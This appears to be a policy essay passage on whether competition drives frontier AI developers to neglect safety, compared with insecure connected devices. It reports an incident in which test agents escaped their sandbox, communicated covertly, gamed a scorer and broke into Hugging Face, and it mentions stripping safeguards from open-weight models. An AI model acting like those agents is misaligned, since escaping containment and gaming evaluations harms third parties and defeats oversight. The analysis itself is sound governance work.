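Checking the other two runs into a problem that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. If we knew enough about AI companies to confirm that racing makes them careless, we would not need the evidence from cameras. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes comparing only the stages at which the two cases are likely to differ. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, illustrates this with aflatoxins, mould poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers could not ethically give aflatoxins to people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process them. The first stage was similar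 in all three, but in the second only mice detoxified the poison very effectively, so rats were the better guide to humans.

A race to market harms the public through similar stages in AI and connected devices. A rival gets close, managers bring the launch forward, staff drop some safety work, the product goes out with a flaw, and the flaw does harm before anyone repairs it. AI could differ from cameras at several stages. Safety work may take more or less time, dropping it may hurt the company more, and the flaw may be easier to repair.

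Khosrowi (2019) warns in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that Steel's method is better at explaining what has happened than at predicting what will. The aflatoxin researchers already knew that people exposed to the poison had more liver cancer, and wanted to know whether the poison caused it. We can watch AI companies compete, but nobody has observed a large AI catastrophe, so we can't examine the last stages of the causal chain. The same factor can also have opposite effects in different settings. Extra lessons may help pupils in one school and hurt them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Publicity might likewise make one company test more carefully and another launch sooner.

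### The features compared

The last column of the table compares the pressure on frontier AI developers to cut safety work with the pressure on device makers.

| Feature | Connected devices | Frontier AI | Pressure in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Hundreds | A handful | Probably lower |
| Reward for being first | Small for cameras | Large | Higher |
| Time that safety work takes | Little for passwords, more for updates | A lot | Higher |
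| What buyers can see | Almost nothing | Everyday mistakes, but not rare dangers | Lower for everyday mistakes |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly strangers | Users, strangers and, in a catastrophe, the developers | Somewhat lower |
| Changes after release | Often impossible | Easy if hosted, no recall if open-weight | Mixed |
| Lawsuits and reputation | Weak, especially for anonymous brands | Stronger | Lower |
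| Worst outcome | Websites and networks offline | Possibly human extinction | Mixed |
| Pressure from rival states | Very little | Strong | Higher |

Frontier AI has few firms because a model costs a great deal to train and little to run, which favours large companies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In Armstrong's model, a race is usually safer with fewer competitors. Similarly, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company races harder when it has more rivals, provided the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. But Vipra and Korinek point out that a few very profitable companies could afford to develop dangerous models sooner and lobby more effectively against safety rules.

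The reward for being first is larger in AI than in cameras, whose owners can easily switch brands. Vipra and Korinek thought early AI companies had a strong advantage but could keep it only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. The advantage may grow as AI takes over more AI research. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half three, so near the end, a company three months behind would be missing half the progress.

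Safety work also slows an AI company down more than it slows a device maker. Testing a frontier model takes time, and safety research uses chips that could otherwise train a stronger model or serve customers. Armstrong's model assumes a trade-off between speed and safety, and this assumption is therefore more realistic for AI than for factory passwords.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of the danger comes from the race. In its main scenario, three racing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if they coordinate their pace. Removing the prize for arriving first closes more than 90% of that gap. The race accounts for less of the gap if the calculation removes the externality before the prize, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

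These figures can't confirm premise 3, because the model's author, Li Gan, set the strength of the race so that the companies would put half their computing power into more capable models. The result shows only how much racing would matter if companies did race that hard.

Buyers of AI can judge more of what they are getting than buyers of cameras can. Users notice false answers and broken code, so companies have a commercial reason to reduce them. But a subscriber can't tell whether the same model would help someone make a weapon, and even specialists struggle to find out, partly because models can often detect a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that red teams, groups that search a model for weaknesses, can miss important kinds of risk. Outsiders also have no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.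 Buyers of AI therefore have much the same trouble judging rare dangers as buyers of cameras have judging security.

An AI catastrophe could hurt the developers too, which gives them a reason to be careful that camera makers lacked. But each developer has a reason to count only its own losses. In Gan's model with three companies, each ignores two thirds of the loss that its speed imposes on the industry, and the public's losses don't enter the calculation.

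Frontier developers are easier to hold to account than anonymous camera brands because they have known addresses, valuable reputations and a lot of money to lose. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Another expected competition to push companies to release models even when they privately understood that very serious harm was likely. Both could be right, because fear of a backlash gives a company the most reason to prevent accidents that people could trace to it and that it would survive, and less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than it owns.

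The worst outcomes from frontier AI are hard to compare with those from connected devices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and existential if humanity could never recover. After Mirai, governments wrote new rules and some makers changed their products, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction, because an argument for extinction must also explain why people would fail to intervene, adapt or recover. The device record can't help explain that, since no botnet has come close to causing extinction. The possible harm makes being wrong about premise 3 more serious, but it doesn't make the premise more likely to be true.

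Rivalry between states adds a pressure to AI development that camera makers hardly felt. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that regulating AI weakens a country in an arms race. It rejects this belief and argues that racing without safeguards brings neither a lasting lead nor better security. But governments that act on the belief can still lower safety, even if it is mistaken.

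Some features in the table matter much more than others, so counting the rows would repeat the mistake about the swans. A race is dangerous when the reward for being first is large and safety work is slow, and both conditions hold more strongly for AI than for cameras. Reputation and the developers' own exposure may block the effect for everyday faults, but they are less reliable against rare, severe ones. Premise 3 is therefore plausible, mainly because of what we know about AI rather than what happened with cameras.

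We can't infer even a minimum effect for AI from the device record. Steel thought the effect of aflatoxins on rats might be a minimum for humans, because the poison damaged human DNA more than rat DNA. AI developers face stronger pressure to race than camera makers did, but they also have protections that camera makers lacked, so the overall effect on AI could be larger or smaller.

### Hosted and open-weight models

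The most important difference is what a company can do about a flaw after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have taken back those copies.

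A host also has less drastic options. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several, including monitoring for unusual activity, limiting each customer's use, investigating abuse and cutting off the people responsible. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy, so an open-weight model is much like a camera whose maker has stopped supporting it.

Suppose a flaw leads to 1,000 harmful uses a day, and the developer has a fix after four days. If the model is hosted, the total is 4,000. If it is open-weight and copies responsible for 40% of the harm never get the fix, another 400 harmful uses follow each day. After a year the total is

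4 × 1,000 + 361 × 400 = 148,400

In some ways an open-weight model is worse than an abandoned camera. A camera's owner might welcome a fix that keeps criminals out, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards will refuse an update that restores them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Old cameras also break, so the number of insecure ones eventually falls, while a model's files can last as long as someone keeps them.

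Open weights also have advantages. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that outside researchers can inspect the models, and that defenders can run them on their own machines without depending on a few companies. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, and so have an interest in defending openness. Tse and colleagues still accept that release is irreversible and that fixes work only if other developers choose to adopt them.

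The largest open-weight models also need a lot of computing power, which many would-be criminals lack. But a well-equipped group can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for others to use. Developers can reduce this risk by finding problems before they publish the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

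The ability to repair hosted models would matter more if open-weight models were far less capable. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag hosted ones by only 6 to 12 months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. If the lag stays that short, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model could be available for anyone to download within a year.

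Openness might also weaken the race. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, so this is an argument for a kind of openness that doesn't yet exist.

Hosting doesn't prevent harm that happens before the fix. Some people used the flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI withdrew it. If a model helps someone carry out a single devastating attack, withdrawing the model the next day is too late.

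Some flaws also have no known fix. After Mirai, camera makers knew how to replace a universal password but often had no way to change the cameras they had sold, whereas an AI host can change its model for every user at once but may not know what change to make. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove from a model that has learned it. According to Tse and colleagues, "unlearning" methods have tended to hide dangerous knowledge rather than erase it, and researchers have undone some of the best methods with further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also get around the safeguards of hosted models with carefully worded requests. The host can still withdraw the model, but it then loses the useful functions too and its customers may go to a rival, so competition can discourage repair as well as testing.

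Because hosted AI is easy to fix, companies may even be encouraged to release models too early. The "sell first, fix later" strategy suits hosted AI far better than it suited cameras. It may be reasonable for clumsy answers, but it is dangerous for any failure the company can't undo.

### Selection and the strength of the evidence

People cite connected devices because their security has been poor. Drug companies also race to market, but rules and liability seem to keep their products reasonably safe. Someone who used the drug industry as the comparison instead might conclude that competition does little harm.

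A calculation shows how much the choice of example matters. Suppose we give a 50% chance to each of two explanations. On the first, races substantially erode safety. On the second, other causes, such as hidden quality and the externality, are enough to produce the neglect. Suppose a record as bad as the device industry's has a probability of 0.8 on the first explanation and 0.6 on the second. After seeing the record, the probability that races erode safety is

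0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 57%

The rise is small because the record would not be surprising under either explanation. The 0.8 and 0.6 are illustrative, but they reflect how poorly racing explains universal passwords and missing compiler settings. With these numbers, raising the probability above 90% would take eight independent industries with equally bad records. Cameras and routers could not count as two, because many share the same suppliers' software.

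The calculation also assumes that we chose the device industry without knowing its record. Suppose instead that someone searches several industries and tells us only that at least one has a bad record. If each industry has the same independent chance of a bad record, the search will almost always find one, whichever explanation is true.

| Industries searched | Chance of a bad record if races erode safety | Chance if other causes suffice | Probability that races erode safety |
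|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 53% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

Including the industries that stayed safe could even lower the probability. If we chose two industries in advance and found one bad record and one good one, it would fall to

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

Drugs would be an unfair example of an industry with a good safety record, because strict regulation could keep them safe even if races normally erode safety. A better test would compare industries where rules are weak and buyers can't easily judge quality, some with a large reward for being first and some without. Researchers would need to choose the industries before looking at any safety records.

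The 57% is also about races in general. To apply it to AI, we multiply it by the chance that nothing in AI blocks the effect. If that chance is 70%, the result is 0.57 × 0.7, or about 40%. The probability that AI companies neglect safety for any reason could be higher, because hidden quality and the externality could cause neglect even without a race.

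## What frontier AI companies have done under competition

According to Premise 4, frontier AI developers will neglect safety. They have been competing for several years, so their own conduct is better evidence than any comparison with cameras. That evidence should meet the same standard of proof as the evidence from connected devices, where much of the neglect had causes other than a race. It must show that a company did less for safety because of a rival.

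### Safety rules that mention rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. But it may relax those safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

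OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One danger is that careful companies could lower their safeguards to nearly the level of the least careful one. Suppose three companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a model that blocks only 40%. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 41% and still have stronger safeguards than the fourth. Only the condition about overall risk would limit them, and each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition.

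OpenAI may use the clause but doesn't have to, and it would have to announce doing so. The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivals to affect its safety decisions, but it is weaker evidence than if the company had actually removed a safeguard.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

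Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on the competition. The first two promises below apply to models that could greatly accelerate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as the lead lasts |
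| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race in which a rival is willing to drop precautions. A company that keeps its promise to be careful only while it leads would behave much like the leader in that model, whose safety level depends on the size of its lead.

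In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons besides competition: a political climate hostile to regulation, and tests that couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need were also very hard for one company to build. According to a RAND report it cited on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. A developer without rivals would face that problem too.

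Still, Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Researchers had to infer connected-device makers' motives from their firmware, but here a company named its rivals as a reason for weakening a safety promise. This is the most direct evidence for premise 4, although a company may also prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that a promise had become hard to keep.

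Anthropic weakened a promise about the future. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause alone, had "not yet arisen", and it promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological weapons. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders still thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that such commitments are worthless. If they are right, a company's published framework is poor evidence of how it will behave when a rival is close.

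### Less time for testing

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI said it changed its methods because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with this pace. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour.

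Every model covered by the framework must undergo automated tests, but a deep dive is optional. If a model scores below the warning level, OpenAI's safety advisers may decide it needs no further examination. Skipping the deep dive saves time and loses little if the automated tests are good, but if they miss a dangerous ability, there may be no second check before release.

A shorter review can be as good as a longer one, because computers can finish in one night work that once took people a week. More frequent testing isn't always better. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequency.

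Some tests can't be hurried, however. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help someone do dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If a trial takes six months and a company releases a new model every two, its results apply to a model that is three releases old. Device makers didn't have this problem with passwords, which a tester can check in minutes.

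Faster releases could come from competition or from cheaper improvements. OpenAI cited the improvements, and even a monopolist would probably release more often if each new model cost less to make. But a monopolist could also wait for the laboratory results without losing customers. Shorter testing is therefore consistent with premise 4 but doesn't establish it.

Public documentation can also lag behind a model's use. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months instead of with each release. If it starts using a riskier model internally, it has 30 days after recognising the increased risk to publish a discussion of that risk. Employees and automated agents may therefore work with a model for weeks before outsiders can read about its risks.

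### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented harm to outsiders came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full abilities.

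METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, communicated on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

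The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face was a bystander, like the websites that Mirai's operators attacked. But about a week after the attack, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, whereas a Mirai victim could hardly tell which camera maker to blame.

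OpenAI had several warnings. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The managers who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
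| 4–5 July | The agents crashed a shared internal service, and staff found signs that they had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents found a new way onto the internet on 8 July, one day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to this kind of incident.

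### What the investigations blamed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour. The agents cheated to get higher scores, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Training had sometimes rewarded a milder form of the cheating. The test made the behaviour worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

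Haste is not among these causes, though two of OpenAI's decisions look hurried. It let the test continue in June, and it resumed testing two days after taking the compromised service offline. Misunderstanding the danger could also explain these decisions, and OpenAI gives that explanation, writing that it hadn't yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. It is still reviewing the procedures that shaped its response.

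METR could not have settled the question, because it looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July and its agreement with OpenAI left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which would include tracing bad behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would also need managers' messages and deadlines to find out whether a rival's progress affected the decision to resume testing.

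CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in August, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The subpoena could reveal such records if it covers them.

The clearest parallel with connected devices is in how companies are organised. Sarah Zatko, who studied device firmware, thought makers left out simple protections because nobody considered it their job to turn them on. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents misbehaving in May, but the people who had to contain them in July didn't know how serious the misbehaviour was. A company can fail this way even without rivals, but its teams may have less time to share information if it is hurrying.

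In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. At least three companies reported similar accidents in one summer, so one unusually careless laboratory can't be the whole explanation. Racing may be the cause, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain agents this capable. Comparing these companies can't separate the two causes because they all had rivals, as did everyone in the race experiment with paired strangers.

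### A shared login

The break-in also involved something close to a universal default password. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same login for an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents used that login to leave one another messages, and later exploited a flaw in the service to turn it into administrator access. One agent also found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had left in a public dataset.

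OpenAI had stopped giving new research jobs the shared login by 6 July, but two days later the agents rebuilt their message board by sending requests to the service without logging in. Better passwords would not have prevented Mirai's November peak either.

OpenAI has money and skilled security staff, so thin margins and inexperience can't explain why it used a shared login. Convenience may explain it better, because one login is easier to manage than thousands. OpenAI wrote that its controls had balanced security against usefulness, given what it understood about the threat at the time. The service was also internal, so strangers on the internet could not simply log in as they could with an exposed camera, and the danger came instead from the agents that OpenAI had put inside.

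### Caution that cost something

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its most advanced training runs and locked away the research model that had led the attack. These steps slowed OpenAI relative to its rivals, which suggests it cared about more than winning. But like Chrysler's recall of vulnerable cars, they came after the accident, so they are better evidence that a company is willing to fix problems than that it is willing to prevent them.

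The pause may not have gone as far as OpenAI's framework requires. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that several outside safety experts believed the incident might have met that threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

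Companies have also held models back before any accident. In April 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, which had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A company loses sales each month it holds a model back, although describing a powerful model also advertises it. Some later delays were involuntary. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

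Rivalry can raise standards, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopted its first safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, found the cost reasonable, and reports that some other companies have since added similar filters. Anthropic is judging the success of its own policy, but the other companies' frameworks are public, so readers can check them. Camera makers had fewer reasons to copy a careful rival, because buyers couldn't see the precautions it had taken.

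OpenAI was unusually open about the Hugging Face break-in. It disclosed its role one day after discovering it, gave METR more than a thousand records of the agents' work and let outsiders publish their findings. But it had little chance of keeping the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it publicly. OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment, but acknowledged considering whether harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

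Safety can also help a company sell its products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that developers may profit from safety if customers demand it or may pursue it because they fear costly regulation, but argues that fierce competition may distort their judgement of how much safety is worth. OpenAI's tests after the incident may illustrate how this works. A model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. The protection was therefore much stronger in the product than in the research environment, where most of the danger was to OpenAI and to strangers.

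We would expect this if companies protect paying customers first, but we would also expect it in an honest test, because OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's mistake was removing them without building a sandbox strong enough to contain the models.

### Employees ask for a common rule

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace that automation deliberately. By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.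 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

An early count gives an idea of how widely employees supported it. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

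More than nine in ten employees at each company had not signed at that point, and thezvi found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuously absent. Not signing doesn't mean disagreeing, since many may not have seen the letter or have avoided speaking publicly. But the letter is better evidence of the views of senior researchers and executives, who were strongly represented, than of the views of the whole workforce.

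The letter's signatories come close to asking for a rule that binds every competitor, as we would expect from companies in a race to the bottom. Some described the pressure in nearly the same terms as the argument from connected devices. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that, by default, competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk.

However, signing required fairly little, because the signatories asked for tools that governments might use later and no company had to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Leading companies may also hope that a limit on frontier AI development would protect them from challengers.

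Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the request fits at least as well with the possibility that the shared danger may be high enough for each company to hold back if it can trust its rivals to do the same. In that case, the companies lack a way to check whether their rivals are holding back, which is close to what the signatories asked for. Felstead adds that companies that agree to slow down together may fear breaking antitrust law, even if the agreement would benefit the public.

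The letter is about pace, and a company under pressure to move fast could still test each model carefully. Developers may also underinvest in safety for reasons that have little to do with speed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists a race for market share as one of several distortions in frontier AI. Another is that safety research benefits competitors who didn't pay for it, so each company does too little. A third is overconfident founders, who could misjudge the danger even without rivals. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and favours insurance as a remedy, but the list still suggests that neglect in AI, as in the camera trade, has more than one possible cause.

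The evidence so far suggests that premise 4 is too strong if it predicts that developers will neglect every kind of safety work. Competition has led AI companies to weaken their written commitments, and OpenAI failed to act on clear warnings. But no published investigation has traced a particular accident to pressure from a rival, and the same companies have paid for some precautions that camera makers never attempted.

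### What experts expect

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that organisations and governments took no new precautions. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score.

On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. They gave dangerous capabilities 21.5%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of human extinction. When the researchers asked them to assume practical precautions, the figure for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%.

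These are opinions, and the researchers warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Part of premise 4 was also built into the question, which defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that increases the risk of their releasing unsafe systems. The experts were therefore estimating how much harm such a race would do, not whether racing makes companies careless. They answered in late 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and the break-in at Hugging Face.

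## Which remedies carry over to frontier AI

The surveyed experts expected practical precautions to make competition between AI developers much less dangerous. Premise 5 is that the precautions that repaired the device market will also repair AI. The premise fails as worded because nobody has repaired the device market. Attackers still hijack millions of cameras and routers, and most of the laws are too new to judge. A weaker version may hold. If a remedy works on one cause of insecure devices, and the same cause affects frontier AI, a similar remedy should help there too.

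| Remedy | Cause it addresses in devices | Is the cause present in frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements | Neglect pays, with or without a race | Yes |
| Disclosure | Hidden quality | Yes, for rare dangers |
| Voluntary codes | Lack of skill | Partly, since nobody fully knows how to contain capable agents |
| Liability and insurance | Externality | Yes |
| Duties to repair | Flaws stay open after sale | Mainly for open-weight models |
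| Limits on pace | Nobody has tried them | Yes, if companies race |

### Security requirements

Britain is following the same route for AI security as it did for devices. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, the European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that spring and into a European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. These steps took about a year, compared with twenty months for devices. The AI standard is still voluntary. With devices, a British law based on the standard took effect almost four years after the standard appeared.

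The code has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should train their staff in AI-specific threats, such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). They should keep a list of their models and data, control who can access them, check their suppliers, and record where the training data came from. They should test the system's security before release, then monitor its behavior, supply security updates, and test any major update as if it were a new model.

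Some of these remedies would have helped OpenAI, which gave many research jobs the same login. An inspector could find a shared login at an AI company about as easily as on a camera. Most of the other principles describe how a company should work, and a company can comply with those only on paper, as some device makers did with their policies on reporting flaws.

None of the 13 principles limits how fast a company develops its models. A developer could follow them all and still release a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. Security still matters for catastrophic risk, because thieves who steal a hosted model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer can't recall the stolen copy, just as it couldn't recall an open-weight model.

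### Disclosure and incident reports

Device labels tell buyers about qualities they can't see. AI disclosure laws are aimed more at regulators and specialists, because few subscribers to an AI service would read a report on tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025 these developers have had to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models from theft. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Felstead notes that such duties raise the minimum standard of safety practices for all developers at once.

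A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. According to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several others committed to signing it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and only Meta refused to sign any of it. Just two companies had committed to the British device code when it came out. The law behind the European code probably explains much of the difference, because a company that refuses to sign still has to comply with the Act.

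California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with billions in revenue to pay for launching a month earlier, so the penalty alone would not deter a company in a race.

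The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most of the listed kinds involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it involved this kind of deception.

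Felstead suggests that companies should also tell one another about accidents and near misses. Anthropic and Meta might have checked their own test environments sooner if OpenAI had warned them when its staff first noticed agents reaching the internet. Rivals learn little from such a warning about who is ahead, so it avoids the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where companies cut back on safety when they learn the race is close.

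### The White House accord

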